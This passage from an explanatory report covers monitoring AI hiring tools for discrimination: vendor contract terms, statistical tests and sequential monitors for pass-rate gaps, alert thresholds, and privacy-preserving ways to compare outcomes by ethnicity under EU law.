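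They illustrate the rest with a fictional case. An employer licenses a screening platform, and 18 months later the vendor buys the company that made the platform's matching model. The version in use no longer matches the one described in the original fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the tool is rejecting some groups more often, no one can tell whether the problem began before or after the purchase. The vendor blames the employer's thresholds, and the employer blames the vendor's model.

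Sharma and Molamohammadi overstate the difficulty when they argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. Their fictional case lacks old model versions, dated settings and stored applications. With those, the vendor could run the same applicants through each version and each threshold, as in the logistics example, and an auditor with access to the results could see which change mattered. Finding the exact cause inside a model might still be difficult, but an employer can go back to an earlier version without knowing it.

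If a vendor's hiring tool uses another company's language model, that supplier is a third party the employer may not know about. The vendor may request the model by a general name, and the supplier can start using that name for a newer version. The hiring tool's own version number stays the same, so the vendor and the employer may not notice the change.

Switching language models can change which group a hiring tool favours. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name and asked whether to call each one back. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured distinctively white names by 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured distinctively Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart, the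 smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger showed no significant gap.

These gaps are fairly small, and Gao and colleagues used a simple prompt rather than a commercial hiring tool. A vendor's instructions and filters could shrink or enlarge the gaps. Still, the results are a good reason to treat a new language model as a new version of the tool, even if the newer model is better overall. The weekly run of fixed test applications can reveal a change that nobody announced.

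A single fault can also affect several employers. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. If one employer discovers a fault in a shared model, the fault probably affects the others too, but only the vendor knows who they are.

### Contract terms that would close the gaps

Employers have the most leverage before they sign. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies refuse to deploy a system until they have access to enough documentation, operational data and evaluation results for an independent assessment. Sharma and Molamohammadi would have contracts state which fairness measure the vendor designed for, who repairs which faults, how quickly and at whose expense. Applied to the cases above, these ideas suggest the following terms:

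- **Notice of changes.** The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any update that could affect scores, including a new language model, along with test results by group. It uses a fixed version of the language model where the supplier offers one.
- **Old versions.** The vendor keeps earlier versions and the data they scored, and runs them again on request. If a supplier retires a language model, the vendor keeps the model's recorded outputs.
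- **Records.** The employer can export the full log, including rejected applicants, during the contract and when it ends.
- **Repairs.** The vendor restores the previous version within one working day if the employer reports a serious disparity, and the contract states who pays for re-examining applicants.
- **Warnings.** The vendor tells every affected customer when it learns of a fault in a shared model.
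- **Audits.** The vendor takes part in audits of the whole system as the employer has set it up, under a confidentiality agreement.
- **Changes of ownership.** These duties continue if another company buys the vendor, and they cover any component the vendor acquires.

Few of these terms would require a vendor to reveal how its model works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse most of them. Cost is a better reason, because storing and rerunning old versions takes money and staff. A large employer or a public agency can probably insist on them, while a small company will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Even a strong contract only divides the costs between the companies, so an employer that is liable to a rejected applicant remains liable whatever the vendor has promised to pay.

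## How can a monitor tell a real disparity from chance?

Even a tool that ignored sex would rarely pass exactly the same share of men and women, because applicants differ from one batch to the next. In the first example, a résumé screener passed 60 of 200 men (30%) and 22 of 100 women (22%), an impact ratio of 0.73. A significance test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

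The usual test for two pass rates begins with the overall rate, which is 82 out of 300, or 27.3%. If sex made no difference, the gap between the groups would vary around zero by a typical amount of

√(0.273 × 0.727 × (1/200 + 1/100)) = 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. Statisticians call this the standard error. The actual gap of 8 points is 1.47 standard errors, a figure known as *z*. Chance would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 14% of the time. By convention, a result is statistically significant if that probability (the *p*-value) is below 5%, which requires a *z* of at least 1.96. This batch is therefore weak evidence that the tool treats women differently.

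With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the impact ratio is still 0.73, but *z* rises to 4.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a million.

The *p*-value of 14% isn't the probability that the tool is fair, and a high *p*-value doesn't show that it is. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data. The 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.48 to 1.12 for the small batch and from 0.64 to 0.84 for the large one. The large batch, with 3,000 applicants, all but rules out chance, but the true ratio could still be 0.80 or higher.

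The test also relies on applications being independent of one another. If everyone applies for four jobs and gets the same result each time, an employer that counts applications rather than applicants will calculate a *z* twice as large as it should be.

### Why the four-fifths rule and the test can disagree

The small batch fails the four-fifths rule without being statistically significant, but a large batch can pass the rule and still show a significant disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women answer a knock-out question, and 99% of the men and 95% of the women pass. The impact ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold, but the gap is statistically significant (*z* = 5.2) and the question rejects women at five times the rate of men. Because the rule compares pass rates, the ratio stays close to 1 when nearly everyone passes, even if rejection rates differ widely.

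With enough applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. If a tool passes 30% of 10,000 men and 28% of 10,000 women, *z* is 3.1. Few employers would rebuild a screener over two percentage points, though a vendor with many customers might want to know the cause. A monitor therefore needs both the ratio, which measures the size of a gap, and the test, which measures the evidence that the gap is not due to chance.

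### How many applicants it takes

The probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size is called its power, and 80% is a common target. To detect a gap between pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Reliably detecting a gap between pass rates of 30% and 24%, which give an impact ratio of exactly 0.80, takes about 855 men and 855 women. With 100 of each, the test would detect the gap only about 16% of the time. Detecting a gap takes far more data when a tool passes few people. For pass rates of 3% and 2.4%, which give the same ratio, it takes more than 11,000 applicants in each group.

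An employer with 25 applicants of each sex a month would need almost three years to reach 855 of each. After one year it would have 300 of each, enough to detect a fall from 30% to about 20%, but not a much smaller one. If its yearly test finds nothing, this shows only that there is probably no very large gap.

Combined groups, such as women over 50, are even harder to test. Suppose they make up 8% of applicants and younger men make up 45%. The large number of younger men slightly reduces the number of older women needed, to about 480, to detect a difference between selection rates of 24% and 30%. But the employer would have to receive about 6,000 applications to get that many older women. Many employers will never be able to test such groups job by job. They can collect results over a longer period, combine similar jobs or ask the vendor to analyse results from several customers, but each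 of these can hide a problem limited to one period, job or employer.

### The problem of repeated looks

A test at the 5% significance level wrongly flags a fair tool one time in 20, on average. An employer that tests a fair tool every week, using new applicants each time, runs 52 tests a year. The probability of at least one false alarm in that year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the employer should expect two or three.

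Testing the running total each week makes a false alarm less likely, because successive totals share most of their data, but the probability of at least one over 52 tests is still about 32%. Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor designed to be right at any single moment will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever.

Testing a tool repeatedly makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. In the earlier example, a vendor updated its model in October, and that month the tool passed 60 of 200 men and 18 of 100 women. Taken alone, that difference is statistically significant (*z* = 2.23, *p* = 0.025). But an employer that tests a fair tool every month has about a 27% chance of seeing a result that extreme at least once a year.

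The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 52 tests, each *p*-value must be below 0.05/52, or about 0.001, which requires a *z* of 3.30. This stricter threshold lowers power, so detecting 30% against 24% in any one test takes about 1,870 applicants per group instead of 855.

For 12 monthly tests, the correction raises the required *z* to 2.87, so October's result wouldn't trigger an alarm. The alarm would come a month later, because October and November together have a *z* of 3.16, which is high enough even if the employer tests every pair of neighbouring months as well as each individual month, 23 tests in all.

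Bonferroni requires the employer to know the number of tests in advance. If monitoring has no end date, the employer can instead lower the threshold with each test so that the thresholds never add up to more than 5%. It can set the threshold for test number *j* at 0.05/2ʲ, but this soon becomes too strict to be useful, since the twentieth test would need a *p*-value below about one in 21 million. A less strict option is 0.05 × 6/(π²*j*²), which gives a threshold of about one in 13,000 at the twentieth test.

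### Intervals that hold at every look

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one after each new result, designed so that, with a stated probability, all of them contain the true value. An employer can therefore check it as often as it likes.

Cano and colleagues give formulas for both kinds of interval. If δ is the permitted probability of error, *t* is the number of applicants so far and the true pass rate is constant, the margins around the observed rate are:

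- for one planned look: √(ln(2/δ) / 2*t*)
- for every look: √(1.1 × [2 ln(π ln(*t*)/√6) + ln(2/δ)] / *t*)

With 1,000 applicants and δ at 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points if it must hold for a single look at the data and 9.4 points if it must hold for every look. With 10,000 applicants, the margins are 1.4 and 3.1 points.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, turn such margins into working monitors. The monitor doesn't need to know how the system works. It does rely on the events following a Markov chain, which means that the probability of each event depends only on the current state and that these probabilities never change. For a hiring tool, the method would work like this:

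1. The employer writes the fairness measure as a formula, such as the men's pass rate minus the women's.
2. The monitor records a 1 for each applicant who passes and a 0 for each who doesn't, with men and women in separate lists.
3. It pairs the first man with the first woman, the second with the second, and so on, and subtracts. Each pair gives 1, 0 or −1.
4. It averages all the pairs so far.
5. It adds a margin of error and reports an interval, for example that the men's rate is between 1 and 18 points higher.

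With 1,000 pairs, the formulas give a margin of error of 8.6 points if the monitor checks the results once, and 18.9 points if the interval must hold at every check. If the true gap were six points, the monitor would need roughly 2,050 pairs for the single-check interval to exclude zero, and about 10,500 for the repeated-check interval. The formulas allow for the most variation the pairs could show, so they guard against false alarms but need many pairs to detect a real gap.

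Henzinger and colleagues tested this monitor on simulated bank lending and college admissions, where they knew the true answers. Its intervals were centred on those answers, and each update took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But the experiments used only the one-look version, and none involved hiring.

They also built a monitor for systems where some of the relevant states are hidden. It works only if the system has settled into a steady long-run pattern and someone knows an upper limit on how long that takes. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, the monitor would need about 4 billion observations to reduce its margin of error from 1 to 0.1 for the simpler of two measures, and about a trillion for the other, the gap in approval rates.

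Employers can usually use the simpler monitor, because one applicant's result rarely depends on the previous applicant's. An exception is a tool that fills a fixed number of places, since each person who passes leaves one fewer place for everyone else.

### Betting against the tool

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a faster method. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that a tool favours men. Before each pair of applicants, the sceptic chooses what fraction λ of the money to bet. The results (1 for a pass, 0 for a rejection) then change the sceptic's wealth:

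new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

With λ at 0.15, the sceptic's wealth grows by 15% when the man passes and the woman doesn't, shrinks by 15% when the reverse happens, and otherwise stays the same. If the tool is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, so the sceptic can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then says that the probability of the sceptic's wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the employer raises an alarm when the $1 has grown to $20, and it can check the total after every pair.

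If the true rates are 30% and 24%, this sceptic would reach $20 after about 660 pairs on average. A single planned test needs more, at 855 applicants per group, but the sceptic had the advantage of a λ of 0.15, which is almost ideal for this gap, and already knew which group the tool favoured. In practice, Chugg and colleagues start with λ at zero and adjust it after each pair, between −0.5 and 0.5, using only earlier results, which takes longer. They prove that the expected time to detect a gap of size Δ grows no faster than (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)), so halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait.

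When one group is larger, the sceptic can bet on the difference between the groups' averages in small batches. To ignore gaps too small to matter, those up to ε, the employer subtracts ε from the difference in each bet, runs two sceptics, one for each direction, and raises the alarm if either reaches $40. Ignoring gaps under two points makes a six-point gap take a little over twice as long to detect. To test for the four-fifths rule, the sceptic bets on 0.8 × (man's result) − (woman's result), which makes no profit on average if the true impact ratio is 0.80 or higher.

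Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with a conventional test on credit, census and health insurance data. They repeated the conventional test both without correction and with thresholds of the 0.05/2ʲ type as a correction. The betting test usually detected unfair models sooner at a given rate of false alarms. The uncorrected test was occasionally faster, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one partway through, the betting test stayed within its intended false alarm rate, but even the corrected test sometimes exceeded its intended rate because the shifting data broke one of its assumptions.

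These results favour betting over repeated conventional tests, but the researchers didn't compare it with other sequential methods. It could also perform worse on hiring data with few applicants per job.

An employer usually monitors several groups or jobs at once. With ten separate betting tests, the Bonferroni approach raises an alarm when any one sceptic reaches $200 (10/0.05). This works well if the tool harms one group badly but wastes evidence if it harms many groups slightly. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study multiplying the sceptics' wealth together instead. If all ten have $1.40 each, the product is about $29, above the $20 threshold. But if one has $100 and the others have 70 cents each, the product is only about $4. They therefore propose a test that balances the two approaches.

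A monitor can multiply results only if they come from separate groups of applicants. Multiplying the results for women by those for older women, for example, would count older women twice. An alarm from the combined test also doesn't show where the problem is, so the employer still has to find it.

### The whole history or a recent window?

In the October example, the average since January was slow to reveal the fall in the women's pass rate. The strength of the evidence also depends on how far back the employer looks:

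| Period included | Impact ratio at end of October | *z* | Impact ratio at end of December | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 0.60 | 2.23 | 0.60 | 2.23 |
| Latest three months | 0.87 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| Since January | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.87 |

By December, three months of data give strong evidence of a problem, but the full year of data, with four times as many applicants, doesn't reach significance. A one-month window shows the change first but never gives strong evidence. An employer with this many applicants should probably track both the one-month and three-month windows and correct for the extra tests. Software such as FairMon, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), lets users choose between the whole history and a sliding window.

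Betting tests also have this problem. A sceptic who keeps λ at 0.15 through 1,000 pairs from a fair tool will typically have less than one cent left. If a six-point gap then opens, the sceptic needs about 1,700 more pairs to reach $20, instead of 660. Adjusting λ helps because the bets shrink when there is no pattern to exploit. Chugg and colleagues prove that their test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but they give no such guarantee for a gap that closes again.

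The employer can also restart the test regularly by giving a new sceptic $1 every month, keeping the old ones betting and raising an alarm when their combined wealth reaches a threshold. With a threshold of $60, false alarms from a fair tool come at least 60 months apart on average. For monitoring with no end date, this guarantee is more useful than a 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring loan-risk models, uses similar restarts to detect changes.

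A monitor can follow a constantly changing rate only if someone knows something about how it changes. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that always lands tails until some unknown moment and always lands heads afterwards. No one could predict the switch from the earlier flips, however many there were.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) covers a case where the changes are known. Its example is a bank whose loans affect its customers' credit scores. A repaid loan raises a customer's score by one point and the average of a group of *N* people by 1/*N*. A default lowers both by the same amounts. The monitor subtracts all the changes so far from each new score, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, then adds the changes back to estimate its current average. It does this for both groups and reports an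 interval for the gap between their averages.

In simulations, the monitor's estimates matched the true gap. A simulated bank that maximised profit also ended up with a smaller gap in credit scores than one that gave qualified applicants in both groups equal chances. The method is of little use for most hiring tools, because nobody knows how much each decision or software update will change a group's pass rate. Using only a recent window of data is cruder but doesn't require that knowledge.

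### How combining jobs can create or hide a gap

Small employers often have to combine jobs to get enough applicants. Suppose a tool screens for two jobs and passes 50% of warehouse applicants and 10% of analyst applicants, regardless of sex. If 400 men and 100 women apply for the warehouse job, and 100 men and 400 women apply for the analyst job, the tool passes 210 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women in total. The combined impact ratio is 0.43 and *z* is 8.3, although men and women passed at the same rate within each job.

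Combining can also hide a gap:

| Job | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 (50%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Analyst | 40 of 400 (10%) | 15 of 250 (6%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 90 of 500 (18%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 1.00 |

Women do much worse in both jobs, but more of them applied for the one that is easier to get.

The Mantel-Haenszel test solves this by comparing men and women only within each job and then adding up the results. For each job, let *W* be the number of women who applied, *M* the number of men, *N* the total and *P* the number of people who passed. If sex made no difference, the expected number of women passing would be *WP*/*N*, with a variance of *WMP*(*N* − *P*)/[*N*²(*N* − 1)]. Then

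*z* = (women who passed − women expected to pass, summed over jobs) / √(sum of the variances)

In the table, the expected numbers of women passing are 89.3 for the warehouse job and 21.2 for the analyst job, or 110.4 in total, but only 90 passed. The variances add up to 28.4, so *z* is −3.8, which is strong evidence of a gap that did not appear in the combined figures. In the first example, where the tool was fair, the expected and actual numbers are both 90, so *z* is zero.

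The test treats the number of people who passed as fixed and considers only which people passed. This suits tools that fill a fixed number of places, and it lets an employer combine months with different cut-offs by treating each month as a separate stratum. *Which Loans, Not How Many* applies a similar idea to loans and keeps the test valid each time a monitor checks the data. *GAAVI* (2026) extends always-valid testing to group differences that depend on many other characteristics, though its guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples.

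Stratifying can hide bias if a tool favours women for one job and men for another, because the differences can cancel out when the results are combined. The employer should therefore still look at the larger jobs separately. It also shouldn't stratify by something the tool itself decided. If the software steers women towards the analyst job, comparing applicants within each job hides that steering.

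### Where to set the alert

The 5% level is a convention and takes no account of costs. A false alarm costs staff time, while a missed disparity costs applicants their chance at a job and may expose the employer to a lawsuit. If π is the probability that a real disparity exists in a given month, the expected monthly cost is

(1 − π) × (probability of a false alarm) × (cost of a false alarm) + π × (probability of a miss) × (cost of a miss)

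The logistics company in the earlier example screens about 500 men and 400 women a month. Suppose its tool normally passes 30% of both, but in one month out of 50 the women's rate falls to 21%. Investigating a false alarm costs $2,000, and the company estimates that missing a bad month costs $40,000. The company raises an alert only when women pass at a lower rate than men.

| *z* needed for an alert | False alarm in a fair month | Chance of catching a bad month | Share of alerts that are real | Expected monthly cost |
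|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 93% | 27% | $160 |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 87% | 41% | $150 |
| 2.50 | 0.6% | 72% | 70% | $240 |
| 3.00 | 0.1% | 52% | 89% | $380 |

The cheapest of these thresholds is 1.96, even though most of its alerts would be false. The strict threshold of 3.00 would miss almost half of the bad months, though it looks more scientific. If a miss cost only $10,000, 2.50 would be cheapest, so the choice depends on what the company counts as the cost of a miss. In a bad month the tool wrongly rejects about 36 women, and a company that considers only its own legal risk will set the threshold too high from those women's point of view.

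Making more comparisons also produces more false alarms. An employer that checks 20 jobs every month for five groups makes 1,200 comparisons a year. A threshold of 1.96 would produce about 30 false alarms, and a threshold of 3.00 fewer than two. The employer could reduce the work by first running a stratified test that combines jobs, then looking at single jobs only when that test shows a gap.

Employers can use different thresholds for different actions. A *z* of about 2 is enough reason to check the log and the version number, which may take an hour. Suspending a tool or accusing a vendor of shipping a faulty update are more serious steps and should require stronger evidence, such as a betting test that has reached its limit or a clear result when the vendor rescores the same applicants with the old version. Both thresholds should also include a minimum gap, such as an impact ratio below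 0.80 or a difference of five points, because otherwise a very large employer will spend its time on trivial differences.

Before it sees any results, the employer should write down these rules, including the period, the groups and the jobs it will combine. Otherwise a manager who dislikes an alert can usually find another period or grouping in which the gap isn't significant.

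## How can outcomes be compared by group when the group data is protected?

An employer can compare results by group only if someone knows which group each applicant belongs to. Employers often know applicants' sex and age but may not know their ethnicity or whether they have a disability. Applicants may not want to tell a company that is deciding whether to hire them, and EU law forbids the company from holding this information unless an exception applies.

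Leaving out protected group data doesn't remove bias. The Dutch education agency had a system that relied on age, education and distance. In *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out that such details can be proxies for ethnicity. They suggest checking whether combinations of the three predict a person's ethnicity, which requires ethnicity data for at least a sample of people.

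There are also good reasons for the restrictions. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the main objections to letting organisations hold sensitive data to check for bias. Storing the data threatens privacy and can lead to further stigma, any database can leak, and organisations could abuse the permission.

An employer can get group data by asking applicants or by guessing. It can protect the data by adding random noise to the results or by splitting each answer so that no single party can read it.

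### Asking applicants

Applicants know their own ethnicity and whether they have a disability, so self-report is usually the most accurate source. The usual method is a voluntary form, separate from the application, that is not shared with the recruiter or the tool.

Many applicants skip the form that asks for their group data. He et al., who include InfoJobs staff, warn that asking can also damage a company's reputation if applicants find the questions intrusive. Ethnic categories differ between countries, so a company that hires in several can't simply add up the answers.

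### Guessing from names and addresses

The standard way to guess an applicant's ethnicity starts with their surname and adjusts for where they live. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname belong to an ethnic minority, and members of that minority are three times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's postcode. The odds that the applicant belongs to the minority are then (0.4/0.6) × 3 = 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

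These guesses are often wrong, because people take a spouse's surname, live in mixed neighbourhoods or have names that are common in several groups. The errors distort the comparison between groups. Suppose a tool passes 30% of 800 majority applicants and 18% of 200 minority applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.60. The guesses are right for 70% of the minority applicants and 95% of the majority applicants. The group labelled "minority" therefore contains 140 minority and 40 majority applicants, and its pass rate is 20.7%. The rate for everyone else is 29.1%, so the ratio appears to be 0.71 instead of 0.60.

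The guesses can also make the disparity look larger than it is. If the tool marked down only applicants with recognisable minority names, it might pass 18 of the 140 whom the guesses identify and 18 of the other 60. The true ratio would still be 0.60, but the ratio based on the guesses would be 0.56.

EU data protection law bans the use of data that reveals ethnic origin unless an exception applies. An employer that records a guess about an applicant's ethnic origin probably needs an exception, just as it would to record the applicant's own answer. New York City forbids auditors from guessing at all. Names and addresses are also almost useless for guessing whether someone has a disability.

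### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. The employer adds a random number to each total before publishing it. A parameter called ε sets how strong the protection is. Including or leaving out any one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.5, that factor is 1.65, and the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to each count.

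Added noise can seriously distort the pass rates of small groups. If 6 of 20 disabled applicants passed, the true rate is 30%, but noise of plus or minus three people could change it to 15% or 45%. If 600 of 2,000 passed, the same noise would move the rate by at most 0.15 percentage points. He et al. give this as a reason to avoid added noise in hiring, where samples are often small.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse if an employer publishes a running total every month, because January's applicants are in all 12 totals and each one reveals a little more about them. To keep ε at 0.5 for the whole year, the simplest method must add noise with a standard deviation of about 34 people to each total. Separate monthly totals avoid this because each application is in only one of them.

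Noise protects applicants from people who read the results. It doesn't protect them from whoever holds the original answers.

### Splitting each answer in two

Multi-party computation lets two or more organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other what they hold. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to compare pay by gender and race across employers. He and colleagues designed a version for hiring, in which the employer works with a trusted third party such as a research centre or a non-profit organisation:

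1. After someone applies, the recruitment site sends them to a page that the third party runs. A code replaces their name.
2. The applicant decides whether to state their ethnicity or other characteristics. The third party turns the answer into a number, or records −1 if there is no answer.
3. The third party draws a random number. It adds this to the applicant's number and sends the sum to the employer as one "share". The other share, which it keeps, is minus the random number. It then deletes the original answer and the random number.
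4. The employer receives a share for every applicant, including those who didn't answer, so it can't tell who did.
5. The employer supplies the tool's rankings and the hiring results. The two organisations' computers then calculate totals for each group from the shares.
6. The software adds margins of error and shows the group results on a dashboard.

A simplified example shows why this works. Six people apply, three from an ethnic minority (coded 1) and three from the majority (coded 0):

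| Applicant | Group code | Employer's share | Third party's share | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 37 | −37 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −11 | 12 | No |
| C | 0 | 52 | −52 | Yes |
| D | 1 | 9 | −8 | Yes |
| E | 1 | −23 | 24 | No |
| F | 0 | 64 | −64 | No |

The employer's shares add up to 128 and the third party's to −125, and the sum of these totals is 3, the number of minority applicants. For the three people who passed, the totals are 98 and −97, so one of them is from the minority. The tool therefore passed one of three minority applicants and two of three majority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.50. The two organisations exchanged only their totals. Real systems draw the random numbers from a huge range and use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the answer.

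In this simplified version, the third party has to know which applicants passed. The full protocol avoids that and can handle many groups. For each applicant, the software checks whether the hidden code matches the group in question, without revealing it, and gets a hidden 1 or 0. It multiplies this by 1 if the applicant passed and by 0 if not, then adds up the results. People who didn't answer have the code −1, which matches no group, so they aren't counted. For combined groups, such as older women, the software multiplies each applicant's hidden results for the two groups.

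The two organisations must not collude. If they compared their shares for applicant D, 9 and −8, they would know that D belongs to the minority. He and colleagues assume the two won't collude because they are independent and have different incentives. That assumption is less convincing if the employer chooses and pays the third party.

They also assume that both follow the protocol. The calculation can't detect false data, so an employer that left out half of its rejected minority applicants would get a better ratio than its true one.

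**The third party sees each answer before splitting it.** So the claim that no single party can read the data is true only of the stored data. Splitting the answer in the applicant's browser would prevent the third party from seeing the whole answer.

**Exact totals can expose individuals.** Suppose the dashboard shows 50 ethnic minority applicants for a job on Monday and 51 on Tuesday, and only one person applied in between. The employer now knows that person is from an ethnic minority, even though the encryption worked. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this. Publishing results only for fixed monthly batches would make it much harder, as would adding a little noise to the totals.

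### What the InfoJobs trial tested

He and his colleagues first ran the protocol on invented data for between 10 and 10,000 candidates. Its results differed from those of an ordinary calculation by about one part in a billion. InfoJobs then ran the trial described earlier, using 1.78 million real applications that 687,638 people made in the first half of 2024.

The 46-minute running time is short enough for monthly or even daily monitoring. Two separate organisations would probably need longer because their computers would exchange data over a network, but a few extra hours would hardly matter.

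The trial mainly tested the engineering. InfoJobs simulated the third party by storing both sets of shares itself, so the trial did not test whether two organisations could run the system together or whether applicants would trust it. The trial used only age and gender, which users had already chosen to give the platform and which aren't special-category data. Nobody had to ask for consent to use ethnicity or health data, and the paper reports no response rate.

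The team also used crude age groups (under 27, 27 to 37 and over 37), based on the ages of the platform's users. A tool that favoured applicants in their early forties and rejected everyone over 55 could look fair, because the over-37 group includes both.

The lack of agreed thresholds limited automatic alerts. Such thresholds are lacking partly because EU discrimination law sets no numerical threshold and requires each case to be assessed in context. He and colleagues therefore let the company set its own thresholds and treat a result beyond them as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination. This is sensible, but an employer can still avoid alerts by choosing a lenient threshold.

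### Why consent to an employer is doubtful

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use special-category data if the person explicitly consents. The consent must be freely given, which means the person must have a real choice.

Job applicants may not have a free choice about sharing protected data, because they may fear that refusing will look uncooperative or that answering will count against them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers consent unlikely to be free where one side has this much power over the other. Ruohonen (2024) concludes in *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* that a company relying on applicants' consent to correct bias in a recruitment system would probably break the law.

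The third party in the protocol is meant to solve this problem. He et al. argue that consent is more likely to be valid if applicants give it to an independent body, the employer has no part in collecting the data, participation is voluntary, and the body uses the answers only to monitor fairness. They add that the body should ask for the data only after applicants know the result of their application.

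The protocol doesn't clearly meet that last condition. As described, applicants go to the third party's page after submitting an application, which is normally well before the result. Applicants who reach the page from the employer's site may also assume it is part of the application, regardless of the text on it.

Consent given to an independent body is probably more valid than consent given to an employer, but it may not be enough. *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination* (Keita, 2025) reports a panel discussion with Nina Baranowska, one of the protocol's designers. According to this account, the protocol is meant to make consent more valid but needs more support from policymakers. Nobody has yet decided which organisations may act as the third party, or who would select and supervise them.

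### Does Article 4a make consent unnecessary?

He and colleagues wrote while the 2026 amendments to the AI Act were still a proposal. They concluded that the act gave no explicit permission to use sensitive data to monitor a tool after launch, and that the proposal wouldn't change this because it covered only training, validation and test data. They therefore saw consent under the GDPR as the only realistic way to use sensitive data for this monitoring.

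For employers, the final text of Article 4a weakens that conclusion. Paragraph 2, which contains their permission, isn't limited to training, validation or test data. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation also treats detecting bias as a matter of substantial public interest, which is a separate GDPR exception that doesn't depend on consent. An employer therefore has a good argument that it may compare live results by ethnicity.

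The argument isn't conclusive, because Article 4a refers to "detection and correction" rather than monitoring and requires employers to delete the data afterwards. The paper's narrower reading is still plausible for vendors, whose permission is tied to Article 10.

Employers need an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR as well as an exception from the ban. A vendor can rely on its legal duty to examine its data for bias, but an employer can't, because paragraph 2 expressly creates no obligation. A private employer would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", a basis that gives applicants a right to object.

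In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that the word "may" in the proposed paragraph 2 would cause legal uncertainty. They asked lawmakers to state clearly if they meant to extend the duty to look for bias. Lawmakers kept "may" and ruled out a duty, but accepted another recommendation, to require strict necessity throughout.

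### Can a third party or an outside auditor see the data?

Under Article 4a, special-category data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". How this rule affects a third party depends on which legal route that party uses.

He and colleagues designed the protocol so that **the third party relies on applicants' consent**. The ban on other parties then probably doesn't apply, because it is a condition for using Article 4a, which adds to the options under the GDPR without removing consent. This approach works only if the consent is valid.

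A third party does not seem able to rely on Article 4a itself, because the article's permission covers only vendors and employers ("providers" and "deployers"). *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes a similar gap in the Act's first draft, which gave data brokers no way to collect sensitive data on behalf of others.

**The employer could rely on Article 4a and hire the third party** as a "processor", a contractor that handles data only on the employer's instructions. The hardest question is whether a processor counts as one of the "other parties". Ruohonen reads the same wording in the original act strictly and concludes that developers who shared sensitive data with outside researchers would break the law.

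The condition probably lets a contractor under the employer's control handle the data, but not an organisation that uses it for its own purposes. Applying the strict reading to every contractor would fit the words, but it would make the permission useless to most companies, because they routinely store data on other companies' servers. Another condition in the same list lets "authorised persons" see the data if they are bound by confidentiality, and doesn't limit this to employees.

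An outside auditor is in a weaker position than a contractor, because a good auditor decides independently what to examine. The safe approach is for the employer to run the calculation and give the auditor only the totals. The auditor can test the software on invented applicants with known results and compare the number of real applications with the employer's log.

A lawyer could also argue that a random share isn't special-category data when its holder can't get the other share, and that sending it to the employer therefore transfers nothing sensitive. This argument would be stronger if the applicant's browser split the answer, because the third party would then never see it. Article 4a doesn't address the point.

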